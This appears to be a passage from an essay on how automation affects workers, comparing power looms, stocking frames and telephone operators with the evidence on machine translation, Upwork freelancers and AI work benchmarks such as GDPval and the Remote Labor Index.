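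In the first decade of the nineteenth century, a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom. It was at best roughly equal to a typical weaver on plain cloth, and worse on fine and patterned cloth. By the mid-1820s, a boy tending two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, far more than the best hand weaver could. Power looms therefore spread in the 1820s after they had overtaken the typical weaver on plain cloth, but while they were still well behind the best weavers on the most difficult cloth. Weavers' pay had started to fall earlier, before the looms clearly outperformed any of them.

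### Fine cloth and growing employment

Fine weavers' skill seems to have protected their work until machines could match it, but it did not protect their pay. Piece rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, at Bolton near Manchester clearly fell after 1800, as did other weavers' earnings. When a trade is easy to enter, people who lose plain work can move into the finer kinds they can learn and push rates down there too. A specialist with years of training would have been harder to undercut. The records don't separate the finest weavers from the rest, so it is unclear how much longer their pay held up.

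Total employment in cotton also grew, from 168,000 in 1788 to 274,000 in 1806 and about 366,000 in 1820. But the average weekly wage across factories and hand looms fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Factory workers earned about 120 pence in both years, so a weaver who got a factory job in 1820 earned half of what hand weaving had paid in 1806.

Spinning shows that this wasn't inevitable. The spinning machines displaced far more labour per pound of cotton than the first power looms did, but they made yarn so much cheaper that weaving, the next stage of production, needed many more people. When weaving was mechanized in turn, there was no comparable trade to absorb the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the British economy were largely flat until at least the 1820s. A forecast that only compared the spinning machine with a spinner would have missed the weavers'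 golden age, and one that extrapolated from spinning would have missed their decline. The economist David Ricardo made roughly the second mistake when he told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, though he changed his mind within two years.

### Stocking frames and "cut-ups"

The most famous attacks on textile machinery began with the stocking frame, which William Lee, an English clergyman, had invented in 1589. In 1811 and 1812, more than 200 years later, knitters around Nottingham broke hundreds of the frames they earned their living on, often in the name of an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd.

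A traditional stocking came off the frame already shaped, with finished edges that a seamer joined. Some employers instead used wide frames to knit flat sheets of fabric, which workers cut into stocking-shaped pieces and sewed up. These "cut-ups" were cheaper and took less skill to make, but their raw edges could unravel and their seams tended to give way.

Knitters complained that cut-ups cheated customers and ruined the trade's reputation. They also complained about low piece rates, payment in goods instead of money, and employers who hired people without a proper apprenticeship. Frame-breakers often spared the frames of employers who paid the accepted rates and made proper stockings, because they objected to how employers used the frames, not to the frames themselves. Their grievance was mainly about pay, and quality mattered to them partly because well-made stockings supported the rates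 for skilled work. A bill to regulate the trade failed in the House of Lords in 1812.

This happened because employers found that customers would accept a worse product, which less skilled people could make on an existing type of machine, so the machine did not have to become more capable. Comparing the frame with the typical knitter, or the best one, would have given no warning, because the relevant change was in what employers chose to sell.

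### What telephone operators did

A telephone call in 1910 began with a light on a switchboard. An operator asked the caller for a number and plugged a wire into the board to connect the call. She usually passed it to a second operator, who rang the other subscriber. At busy times the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators looked up numbers, dealt with faults and set up long-distance connections.

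In later versions of Strowger's system, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved a series of selectors until they completed a circuit to the right telephone. This equipment replaced the operator's physical work of connecting a local call. Customers now had to specify the number exactly, so the machine never had to process speech or a half-remembered address. This made the task much easier to automate than a comparison with a human operator would suggest.

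AT&T had to teach the public to place its own calls, using newspaper and radio announcements, cinema previews and demonstrations in person. Some customers resented having to do this. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial had only ten positions. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.

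### Why AT&T waited

AT&T was slow to adopt automatic switching at first because the equipment wasn't good enough, according to company records examined in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found neither significant savings nor better service than its operators gave. Automatic switching didn't match manual service on connection times and error rates until about 1917. AT&T then advised its regional companies to adopt it in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. Smaller independent companies had used automatic switches earlier, especially in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

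A good switch was also of little use on its own, because AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, billing and prices around operators. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, although the final changeover, or "cutover", took only minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. One central task, such as switching calls, is part of every other activity in the firm. Automating a task lowers an activity's unit cost by α/2, and the firm saves a further β if the central task and the activity's own task use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. Suppose the unit cost is 1 before any savings, α/2 is 0.10 and β is 0.15. An all-manual activity costs 0.85. Automating only the central task raises the cost to 0.90, because the two tasks no longer use the same technology. Automating both lowers it to 0.65. Whenever β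 is greater than α/2, a machine that beats the worker at one task can still make production more expensive, so the firm will either automate the whole system or leave it alone, and the whole system may cost too much to replace.

Even after AT&T had solved these problems, adoption depended on the size of the market. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for a town with 1,000 telephones and a billion for a city with 45,000. Large cities therefore needed more operators than small towns, and more skilled ones, and their calls passed through more operators. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, served about 2,000 people.

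AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly does not easily explain its slowness, because regulation let it use capital spending to justify higher rates, which gave it a reason to invest in switches. State-run telephone services took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's dates were 1912 and 1991.

For telephones, the typical-worker threshold predicts the start of adoption well. AT&T's programme began within about two years of the machine matching ordinary manual service on local calls. The best operator's skill was irrelevant because callers couldn't choose her, and the machine did not replace the experienced operators who handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. The threshold predicts the rest of the timeline badly, because manual service lasted another 61 years on Santa Catalina Island, even though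 the machine could match it there too. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even though almost a third of Bell telephones had dials by then. Growth in telephone use hid the machine's effect on the national total, though the effect was visible in the cities where it was installed. The total fell to 153,000 in 1940.

### The displaced operators

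Because exchanges switched to dial at different times, economists can compare cities. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied about 2,850 US cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. They used newspaper reports and company records to date each city's first switch to dial, and found that 261 had switched by 1940. In cities of this size, everybody usually switched at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did so in 1939.

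The number of young operators fell by 50–80% immediately after a cutover. To find out what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers matched records using family trees that genealogists had compiled online. They compared these operators with operators in cities that had not switched, and with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

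Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. This effect is larger than it sounds, because turnover was as high as 40% a year and many women would have left anyway. Operators were normally more likely than similar women to hold the job ten years on, and the cutovers shrank that gap by about a third. Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it, suffered most. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had work, those whose cities had switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

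These estimates rank occupations by women's typical earnings in 1940, so they can't show pay cuts within an occupation. A US government survey from the period gives some idea of what happened to individual operators. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs elsewhere, for example in shops and offices. Many were unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

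### The young women who came later

Cutovers closed off a common first job for young women. Nearly all operators were white, American-born women, and at any one time the job employed about 4% of working women aged 16 to 25 in that group. Because turnover was high, the loss of the job may have removed an entry-level opportunity for 10–15% of these women in the most affected generations.

Yet Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in employment among the young women who reached working age after a cutover. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03. The second figure is uncertain by about 0.8 points in either direction, so the data can't quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. But growth in other occupations makes it more plausible that other jobs fully replaced the lost ones. Among young women with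 jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.52 and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81.

Some of the new jobs were worse than the old ones. Women in their early twenties often moved into secretarial work at similar pay, while teenagers more often became waitresses, who earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross detected no general fall in young women's wages, but their wage data are limited, so a change of 10% in either direction remains possible.

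Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery probably happened because employers found new uses for the available workers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, though they did not find this pattern for waitresses. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The switch to dialling was therefore close to so-so automation for everyone except AT&T.

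That recovery depended on local conditions. Young women's employment fell after cutovers in cities where the Great Depression struck hardest, and it held up less well in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men. The shock was also narrow, affecting about 2% of young women's jobs in a city. Typing and secretarial work offset about a third of the loss, which was possible because the machines that replaced the operators did not automate typing.

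## Machine translation and online freelance work

Translation and online freelancing show what buyers do with a cheaper, weaker substitute when they can adopt it quickly. A hotel that wants its website in Spanish can switch from a translator to a free online tool in an afternoon, and a client who hires freelancers by the project can stop using them after any one. AT&T, by contrast, had to rebuild its exchanges before it could do without operators.

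### Translators' jobs

Google launched its translation service in 2006 and a mobile app in 2010. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied what happened to American translators after the app came out. They compared 695 local labour markets, using regional interest in Google Translate to measure adoption, and found that translator employment did worse where adoption was higher. Regions differ in many other ways, so the study also used an instrumental variable, which influences adoption but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. Placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where machine translation should have had no effect, supported the result.

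Frey estimates that employers would have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Regions that used machine translation heavily also had fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, although the decline was smaller in IT and engineering. The US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, so revenue was a poor guide to translators' prospects.

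*Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, a reply from the translation vendor wxrks, questions the measure of adoption, arguing that the people who search for Google Translate are mostly casual users, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts. Translators also work remotely. If a firm in Ohio stops sending documents to a translator in Texas, adoption rises in Ohio but the job disappears in Texas. This would tend to hide the effect in a regional comparison, but it also makes the national total of 28,000 less certain.

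In April 2023, Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. Michigan Public (2024) cited an official forecast that the number of US translators and interpreters would grow by about 4% over the next decade. Neither contradicts Frey and Llanos-Paredes, because an occupation can keep growing while machine translation slows its growth.

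According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026), translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for the whole economy. Those figures cover only employees. On large online marketplaces, the number of new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

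Translators' relative pay peaked around 2010, and growth in their numbers almost stopped at about the same time. Google Translate was then far worse than a typical professional. GPT-4, released in 2023, made about as many errors as junior and mid-level translators. A forecaster who waited for machines to match the typical translator would have missed more than a decade of slower job growth.

Google switched its machine translation to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* that people sold fewer translations on a large online marketplace after the switch. Individual translators also lost sales, and the effect was stronger for texts with analytical content. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a talk about the same change, reported a larger effect on standardized translation jobs than on creative ones.

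### How many errors a buyer can accept

Translation errors matter much more to some buyers than to others. In 2023, Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that people still did legal and medical translation because errors there had such serious consequences. For other texts, a machine draft checked by a person was about 40% cheaper than ordinary translation, and customers responded by having more text translated.

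In *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, Infante models how the cost of errors determines whether machine translation saves a firm money. The firm in the model translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, so a book costs $18,000, or $3.60 a sentence. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but carefully checking the draft against the original takes 100 hours, or $6,000, and the reviewer also has to redo every wrong sentence. The firm can instead publish the draft unchecked and lose $50 of future business for each wrong sentence.

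If the machine gets a share *a* of the sentences right, the three options cost roughly:

- $18,000 for a human translation
- $6,000 + $18,000(1 − *a*) for a corrected machine draft
- $250,000(1 − *a*) for an unchecked machine draft

Correcting a machine's draft becomes cheaper than translating from scratch once the machine gets about a third of the sentences right (a little over 35%, according to Infante). At 90% accuracy, a book takes 130 hours of human work instead of 300. Using the draft unchecked becomes the cheapest option only at about 97.4% accuracy, when about 130 sentences in the book are still wrong. At that point, the human work the firm needs drops from 108 hours per book to zero.

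Infante admits that the $50 is arbitrary. Changing it moves the last threshold a long way.

| Cost of each published error | Correcting a draft is cheapest from | Publishing unchecked is cheapest from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | never | 28% accuracy |
| $10 | 33% | 81% |
| $50 | 33% | 97.4% |
| $500 | 33% | 99.8% |

The $5 row resembles casual reading, where people use raw machine output and nobody hires a reviewer. The $500 row is closer to a contract. As in the copywriting example, no row depends on how the machine ranks among professionals. Infante distinguishes a system's ceiling, the hardest task it can sometimes do, from its floor, the easiest task it sometimes fails. In people the two are usually close together. A machine can translate a difficult paragraph better than most professionals and then drop a "not" from an easy sentence, and people still hire reviewers because of errors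 like that.

The model treats every error as equally bad and assumes that human translators and reviewers make none. If people also publish mistakes, unchecked machine translation becomes the better option earlier than the table shows. Real texts also mix easy and hard passages, which would make the drop from 108 hours to zero more gradual. Higher demand can protect translators' jobs only until that drop, because afterwards extra books bring them no work.

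Literary translation fits the model badly, because a translated novel can read poorly even if every sentence is correct. The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature?* (2025) describes a dispute over publishers who want translators to polish machine drafts. One critic still saw some promise in using the tools, with good editing, for small-press books that often get overlooked. A machine translation of such a book may not take work from a translator, because the book would otherwise have gone untranslated.

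### Paid to correct

Much of the remaining translation work is now "post-editing", which means correcting machine output. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half, even though errors in such texts can be costly.

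To earn as much per hour as before, Čermoch would have to work more than three times as fast. In Infante's model, reviewing even a perfect draft takes a third as long as translating the text from scratch. If that held for subtitles, $1.50 would not pay for a careful review at the old hourly rate, even if the machine made no mistakes. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called thorough checking "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

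In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that clients treat correcting machine translations as something almost anyone can do, although mistakes in fluent text are hard to spot. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse this work, and less skilled people are taking their place. Some companies are dropping the human check. These accounts come from interviews, so they can't show how common each response is. But they suggest that the best translators could lose their market before any machine equals them, if agencies cut what they will pay for quality and those translators leave.

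### Fewer contracts on Upwork

Upwork is an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for short projects, and it publishes each freelancer's work history. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used these histories to follow about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. After image generators were released, designers and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less by the same comparison.

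Hui and colleagues found that skill did not protect freelancers, as they had thought it might, by any of their measures. They also found suggestive evidence that the top freelancers lost more. WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) lists the measures as the number and level of past jobs, hourly rates and Upwork's "top-rated" badges.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extended the record to early 2026. They counted 2,259,060 contracts over 21 quarters among 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022. Each of 102 job categories had an AI exposure score based on the share of tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast without loss of quality. Translation scored 0.80, most writing about 0.6, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% relative to unexposed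 ones.

The comparison group may also have lost work to AI. The scores cover only language models, so graphic design counts as unexposed, although Hui and colleagues estimate that image generators had already reduced designers' work. Most software development scores only 0.05. If the comparison group did lose work to AI, translators and writers lost more than 7%. The scores also give legal translation the same 0.80 as general translation, so they can't show whether high stakes protected anyone.

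### Did clients stop paying for skill?

Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know how clients choose among freelancers. They divided each profile into four parts: self-presentation, credentials, reputation and posted hourly rate. A language model turned the text into lists of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers. A statistical model then used these numbers and the rest of the profile to predict each freelancer's contracts in each quarter.

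The study divided the prediction among the four parts using Shapley values, which average what a part adds over every order in which the parts could enter the model. In a simplified example with only two parts, the average freelancer gets 10 contracts. Knowing one freelancer's profile raises the prediction to 13, knowing her price raises it to 11, and knowing both raises it to 15. The profile adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3.5. The price's value, calculated the same way, is 1.5, and the two values add up to the 5 contracts above the average.

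In the most exposed categories, the combined value of the three skill signals fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed categories, while the value of price rose by 1.1%. The model still predicted demand about as well as it had before ChatGPT, explaining roughly a third of the variation between freelancers. The four values have to add up to predicted demand, and demand fell by about 7%, so some of them had to fall. Siddiq and Zhang point this out, and put more weight on the finding that the value of price rose while the values of all three skill signals fell.

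Even that pattern can arise when clients value skill as much as ever. A translator's title, past employers and earlier contracts show what she does as well as how good she is. When clients buy less translation, the model will predict fewer contracts for anyone whose profile reads like a translator's, and the estimated contribution of the three skill signals will fall.

Siddiq and Zhang ran two further tests that address the question more directly. They split the freelancers into halves, once by the strength of their skill signals before ChatGPT and once by price, and checked whether the gap in demand between the halves changed more in exposed categories.

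| Change in the most exposed categories, relative to unexposed ones | Whole period after ChatGPT | Final year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Combined value of skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Value of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand for stronger profiles relative to weaker ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand for dearer freelancers relative to cheaper ones | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

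Clients might have begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality. If they had, more expensive freelancers should have gained, but the last row shows that they did not.

Neither result is strong evidence on its own. Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the job categories 2,000 times. For the whole period, 35% of the shuffles gave a change in the premium for strong profiles at least as large as the real one, and 41% did so for the price gap. For the final year, the shares were 17% and 12%. Only 4.4% of shuffles for the whole period, and 0.5% for the final year, produced both changes together in the expected direction. The evidence that clients moved towards cheaper freelancers with weaker profiles is therefore fairly good for the final year and weak before it.

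### Bigger projects at the same hourly rate

Some of the demand has moved to other kinds of work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a November report by OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing, a common use of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Postings for video and animation, for which people seldom used ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. This pattern held in 43 of 63 categories.

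Chin and colleagues also looked at postings in which clients sought AI skills, required AI tools or wanted AI output improved. These postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same category and month. They also more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, such as generating a video with AI, editing it and adding motion graphics.

The larger budgets seem to pay for more work rather than scarcer skill. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days when the job was AI-related, but the posted hourly rate was only 1.5% higher. The comparison is descriptive and can't show whether the people who lost writing contracts got the new projects.

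### Why good freelancers lost work too

Clients may have cut back on hiring the best freelancers, even if machines were still worse, because most jobs need only adequate work. A high rating doesn't mean that a freelancer's jobs are difficult, and an excellent copywriter may spend most of the week describing garden chairs. Because she charges more than other writers, trying a machine in her place can be worthwhile even if it seldom succeeds. She would keep her advantage on jobs that need her skill, but there may be few of them.

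Brookings' Upwork study, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, suggests instead that weaker freelancers can use AI to produce work close to that of top ones, so clients have less reason to pay extra. On this account, top freelancers are competing with cheaper freelancers who use AI, and AI alone may still be well below the top freelancers' level.

Buyers may also be unable to judge quality, because AI makes it easy to write an impressive application. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that cover letters became less informative to employers once freelancers had an AI writing tool, and that employers relied more on past work on the platform. If this fully explained the changes on Upwork, reputation should have become more important, but Siddiq and Zhang found that its importance fell about as much as that of self-presentation. This is only weak evidence against the explanation,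 because their measure of reputation includes the titles of past contracts, which also reveal the freelancer's occupation.

A client who can't read Japanese can't tell an excellent Japanese translation from a mediocre one. Such a client may once have paid for a translator with a good reputation as insurance, and may now accept a machine translation without noticing the difference. Contract data don't show whether a client missed the difference or noticed it and didn't mind.

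Displaced freelancers may compete for the remaining work, as displaced weavers did for fine cloth. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers more exposed to AI shifted their bids towards higher-value contracts, although specialized skills limited how far they could move. This shift would mean more competition for the people already doing that work. Siddiq and Zhang can't measure this effect because they have no data on bids and have posted rates only from March 2026.

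Competition can't explain everything, because it moves contracts between freelancers without reducing the total number of contracts. Siddiq and Zhang's 7% can't show whether demand fell, because they left out anyone without a contract in 2022, so work that went to newcomers would look like lost demand. But the numbers of new translation projects and content-writing posts both fell, so clients were buying less of this work.

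The data can't show whether strong freelancers lost ground because adequate work was enough, because AI improved their cheaper rivals, or because clients couldn't see the difference. Separating these explanations would require the original job posts, the bids on each one, and blind grades for the finished work. The data also don't cover the best human workers. Siddiq and Zhang's "strong" freelancers are the upper half of their sample, and Hui and colleagues could not determine whether Upwork's best were highly skilled by the standards of people outside it.

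## Office tasks graded as acceptable, average or superior

Freelance contracts show what clients buy but not how good the work is, so researchers have to grade AI's output to compare it with that of a typical worker or an expert. The result depends on the standard they choose. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters for ordinary written work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which grades the same AI answers against three standards.

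### One set of answers, three standards

Mertens and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, started with O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of the database's 18,786 tasks that a language model might help a worker finish in at least 10% less time. This left out mainly physical work. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into realistic assignments, or "instances", of about 150 words each. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

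Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each instance in up to 700 words. The researchers recruited graders online who had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and did not tell them that AI had written the answers. Each grader rated all five answers to an instance from 1 to 9, according to what a manager would think of them. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible task times and similar problems. The final dataset contained 60,845 ratings.

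| Score | Meaning | Share of answers | This score or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | Needs editing or redoing | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | about 10% | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits | about 23% | 49.7% |
| 9 | "Superior", or better than an average worker's, without edits | 27% | 27% |

Only about one answer in ten was good enough to use but worse than an average worker's. Requiring average quality would therefore rule out just a sixth of the usable answers, while requiring better-than-average quality would rule out more than half. The bigger problem for most employers would be the 40% of answers that they couldn't use without further work. Even so, if checking is as cheap as in the earlier copywriting and GDPval examples, a 60% success rate is far above the break-even rates of 15% and 24% found there.

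Mertens and colleagues also estimated how success depends on the length of a task. In their logistic regression, the probability that an answer meets a given standard is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*α* + *β* log<sub>10</sub> *T*)</sup>),

where *T* is the number of minutes a person would need. For a score of at least 7, *α* is 1.02 and *β* is −0.27, which gives a success rate of 63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks. For a score of 9, the rates are 29% and 25%. Longer tasks were thus only slightly harder for AI, whichever standard the graders applied. On METR's software tasks, the same tenfold increase in length would cut a 60% success rate to about 34%.

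The study's title contrasts a "crashing wave" with a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, a slightly better model suddenly succeeds at a whole group of tasks that earlier models nearly always failed. In a rising tide, results improve gradually on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, so AI should reach the typical worker's standard on a growing share of written tasks over several years, and workers should get some warning.

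Success at the lowest standard ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The study left out purely physical tasks, so the figure for mechanics covers their paperwork and other written work, and doesn't mean they are easier to replace than paralegals.

### What "superior" means

A score of 9, the highest on the scale, means only that an answer was better than an average worker's. A slightly above-average worker could earn it. The 27% therefore doesn't measure how often AI matches the best lawyer or financial analyst.

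Human workers would probably score 9 on less than half of their work, since some of it is about average and some is worse. Fortune (2026), reporting on an earlier version of the study, noted that AI's success rate at this standard never exceeded 50%, and concluded that AI replacements were more likely to fail than succeed at jobs requiring several steps, creativity or precision. That conclusion doesn't follow from the success rate, because the same reasoning would imply that ordinary employees usually fail at their own jobs.

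Mertens and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Graders relied on their own idea of an "average worker", and nobody knows how often real workers would have scored 7 or 8 on the same assignments. If people sometimes hand in work that needs editing, AI's 60% is closer to human performance than it looks.

### Projections for 2030

The overall figures include models from as early as 2023. By the lowest standard, the success rate of the best models of each period on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extended this trend to 2030.

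| Standard | All models in the study | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than the average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

The projection assumes that the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grow by a constant factor each year, about 1.5 based on the observed gains. A task with a 60% success rate in mid-2024 has odds of 1.5 to 1. At that pace, its odds would reach about 14 to 1 by the start of 2030, a success rate of 93–94%.

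If the projection is right, the difference between "minimally sufficient" and "superior" would shrink from 33 percentage points now to between 6 and 10 in 2030, so the choice of standard would matter much less. Soon after AI could do most written tasks acceptably, it would do most of them better than the average worker. The study can't show how much longer AI would then need to match the best people.

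The projection for the highest standard is the least certain. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years at the lowest standard and every 3.2 to 4.5 years at the highest. Much of the projected rise in success rates to 78–91% at the highest standard therefore comes from the assumed curve, which is steepest near 50%.

Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. The projections are an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up. They tested no model released after August 2025, and later models have improved quickly on other tests of office and freelance work.

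The assignments were also easier than real work in some ways. Each one contained all the information needed to do it, and GPT-5 had checked that a language model could complete it with text alone. The models didn't have to find a missing file, operate accounting software or ask a colleague what a client meant. The graders judged each answer by reading it, so an answer with a mistake that would be noticed only weeks later could still have earned an 8. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that employers can or should automate today.

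### GDPval and the experienced professional

For GDPval, the OpenAI test behind the earlier break-even example, professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks and finished work for each, such as documents and slides. According to Gizmodo, other professionals from the same field then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or the two were equally good.

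Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks that OpenAI used for its first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, won or tied 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

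These percentages make AI look slightly better than it is because they count ties along with wins. A model that won 40% of the comparisons, tied 10% and lost 50% would score 50%, even though it lost more often than it won. With the same share of ties, a model that won as often as it lost would score 55%.

Later results often compare AI models with each other instead of with people. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on its adapted version of GDPval, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol but took far fewer steps per task (24 against 45). These scores don't show whether either model beats a professional. They are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and a 45-point gap means that the older model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

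Parity on GDPval means a model's work was about as good as one experienced professional's version of the same task. This is a higher standard than the imagined average worker in the MIT study, but well below the best person in the profession.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, gives AI entire freelance projects to do, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, at a cost of over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median time was about 11.5 hours and the median cost about $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety.

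Human judges compare the AI's finished project with the one a client paid a professional to do. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where they consider the AI's version at least as good. The developers also describe such AI work as work a paying client would accept. That standard is slightly different, because a client might accept something worse than the professional's version if it cost $5 instead of $200, as buyers of machine translation often do.

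At launch, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. The results came from a panel of 40 judges, according to Jones (2025) in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), or 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

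Better models account for only part of this increase. For the new results, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticized the work until it approved it. An employer could use the same methods, so the higher figure is still a fair estimate of what AI can do.

The Center for AI Safety shows three Fable 5 projects as examples, none of which would have been acceptable as finished work. In one, a client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. In another, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen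 and had no surface textures.

A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. An AI judge made similar mistakes when the Center for AI Safety tested one as a cheaper alternative to people. The Center had tuned the judge to match human ratings of older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Checking such a project properly means opening the files in professional software, which current AI does badly. Checking AI work may therefore become harder to automate as the work looks better on the surface.

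The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. On a $200 project, an AI that spent the full $150 would have to succeed at least 75% of the time to break even, not counting the cost of checking its work. Most projects stayed under the limit, and many cost the client more than $200, so replacing some human work could still save money.

Longer projects were no harder for AI, whereas in the MIT study success fell slightly as tasks got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

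### Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, researchers led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, posted another test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,490 assignments in 55 fields, drawn from work that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. Examples include building a 3D model from a blueprint and extracting the accounts from a company's annual report.

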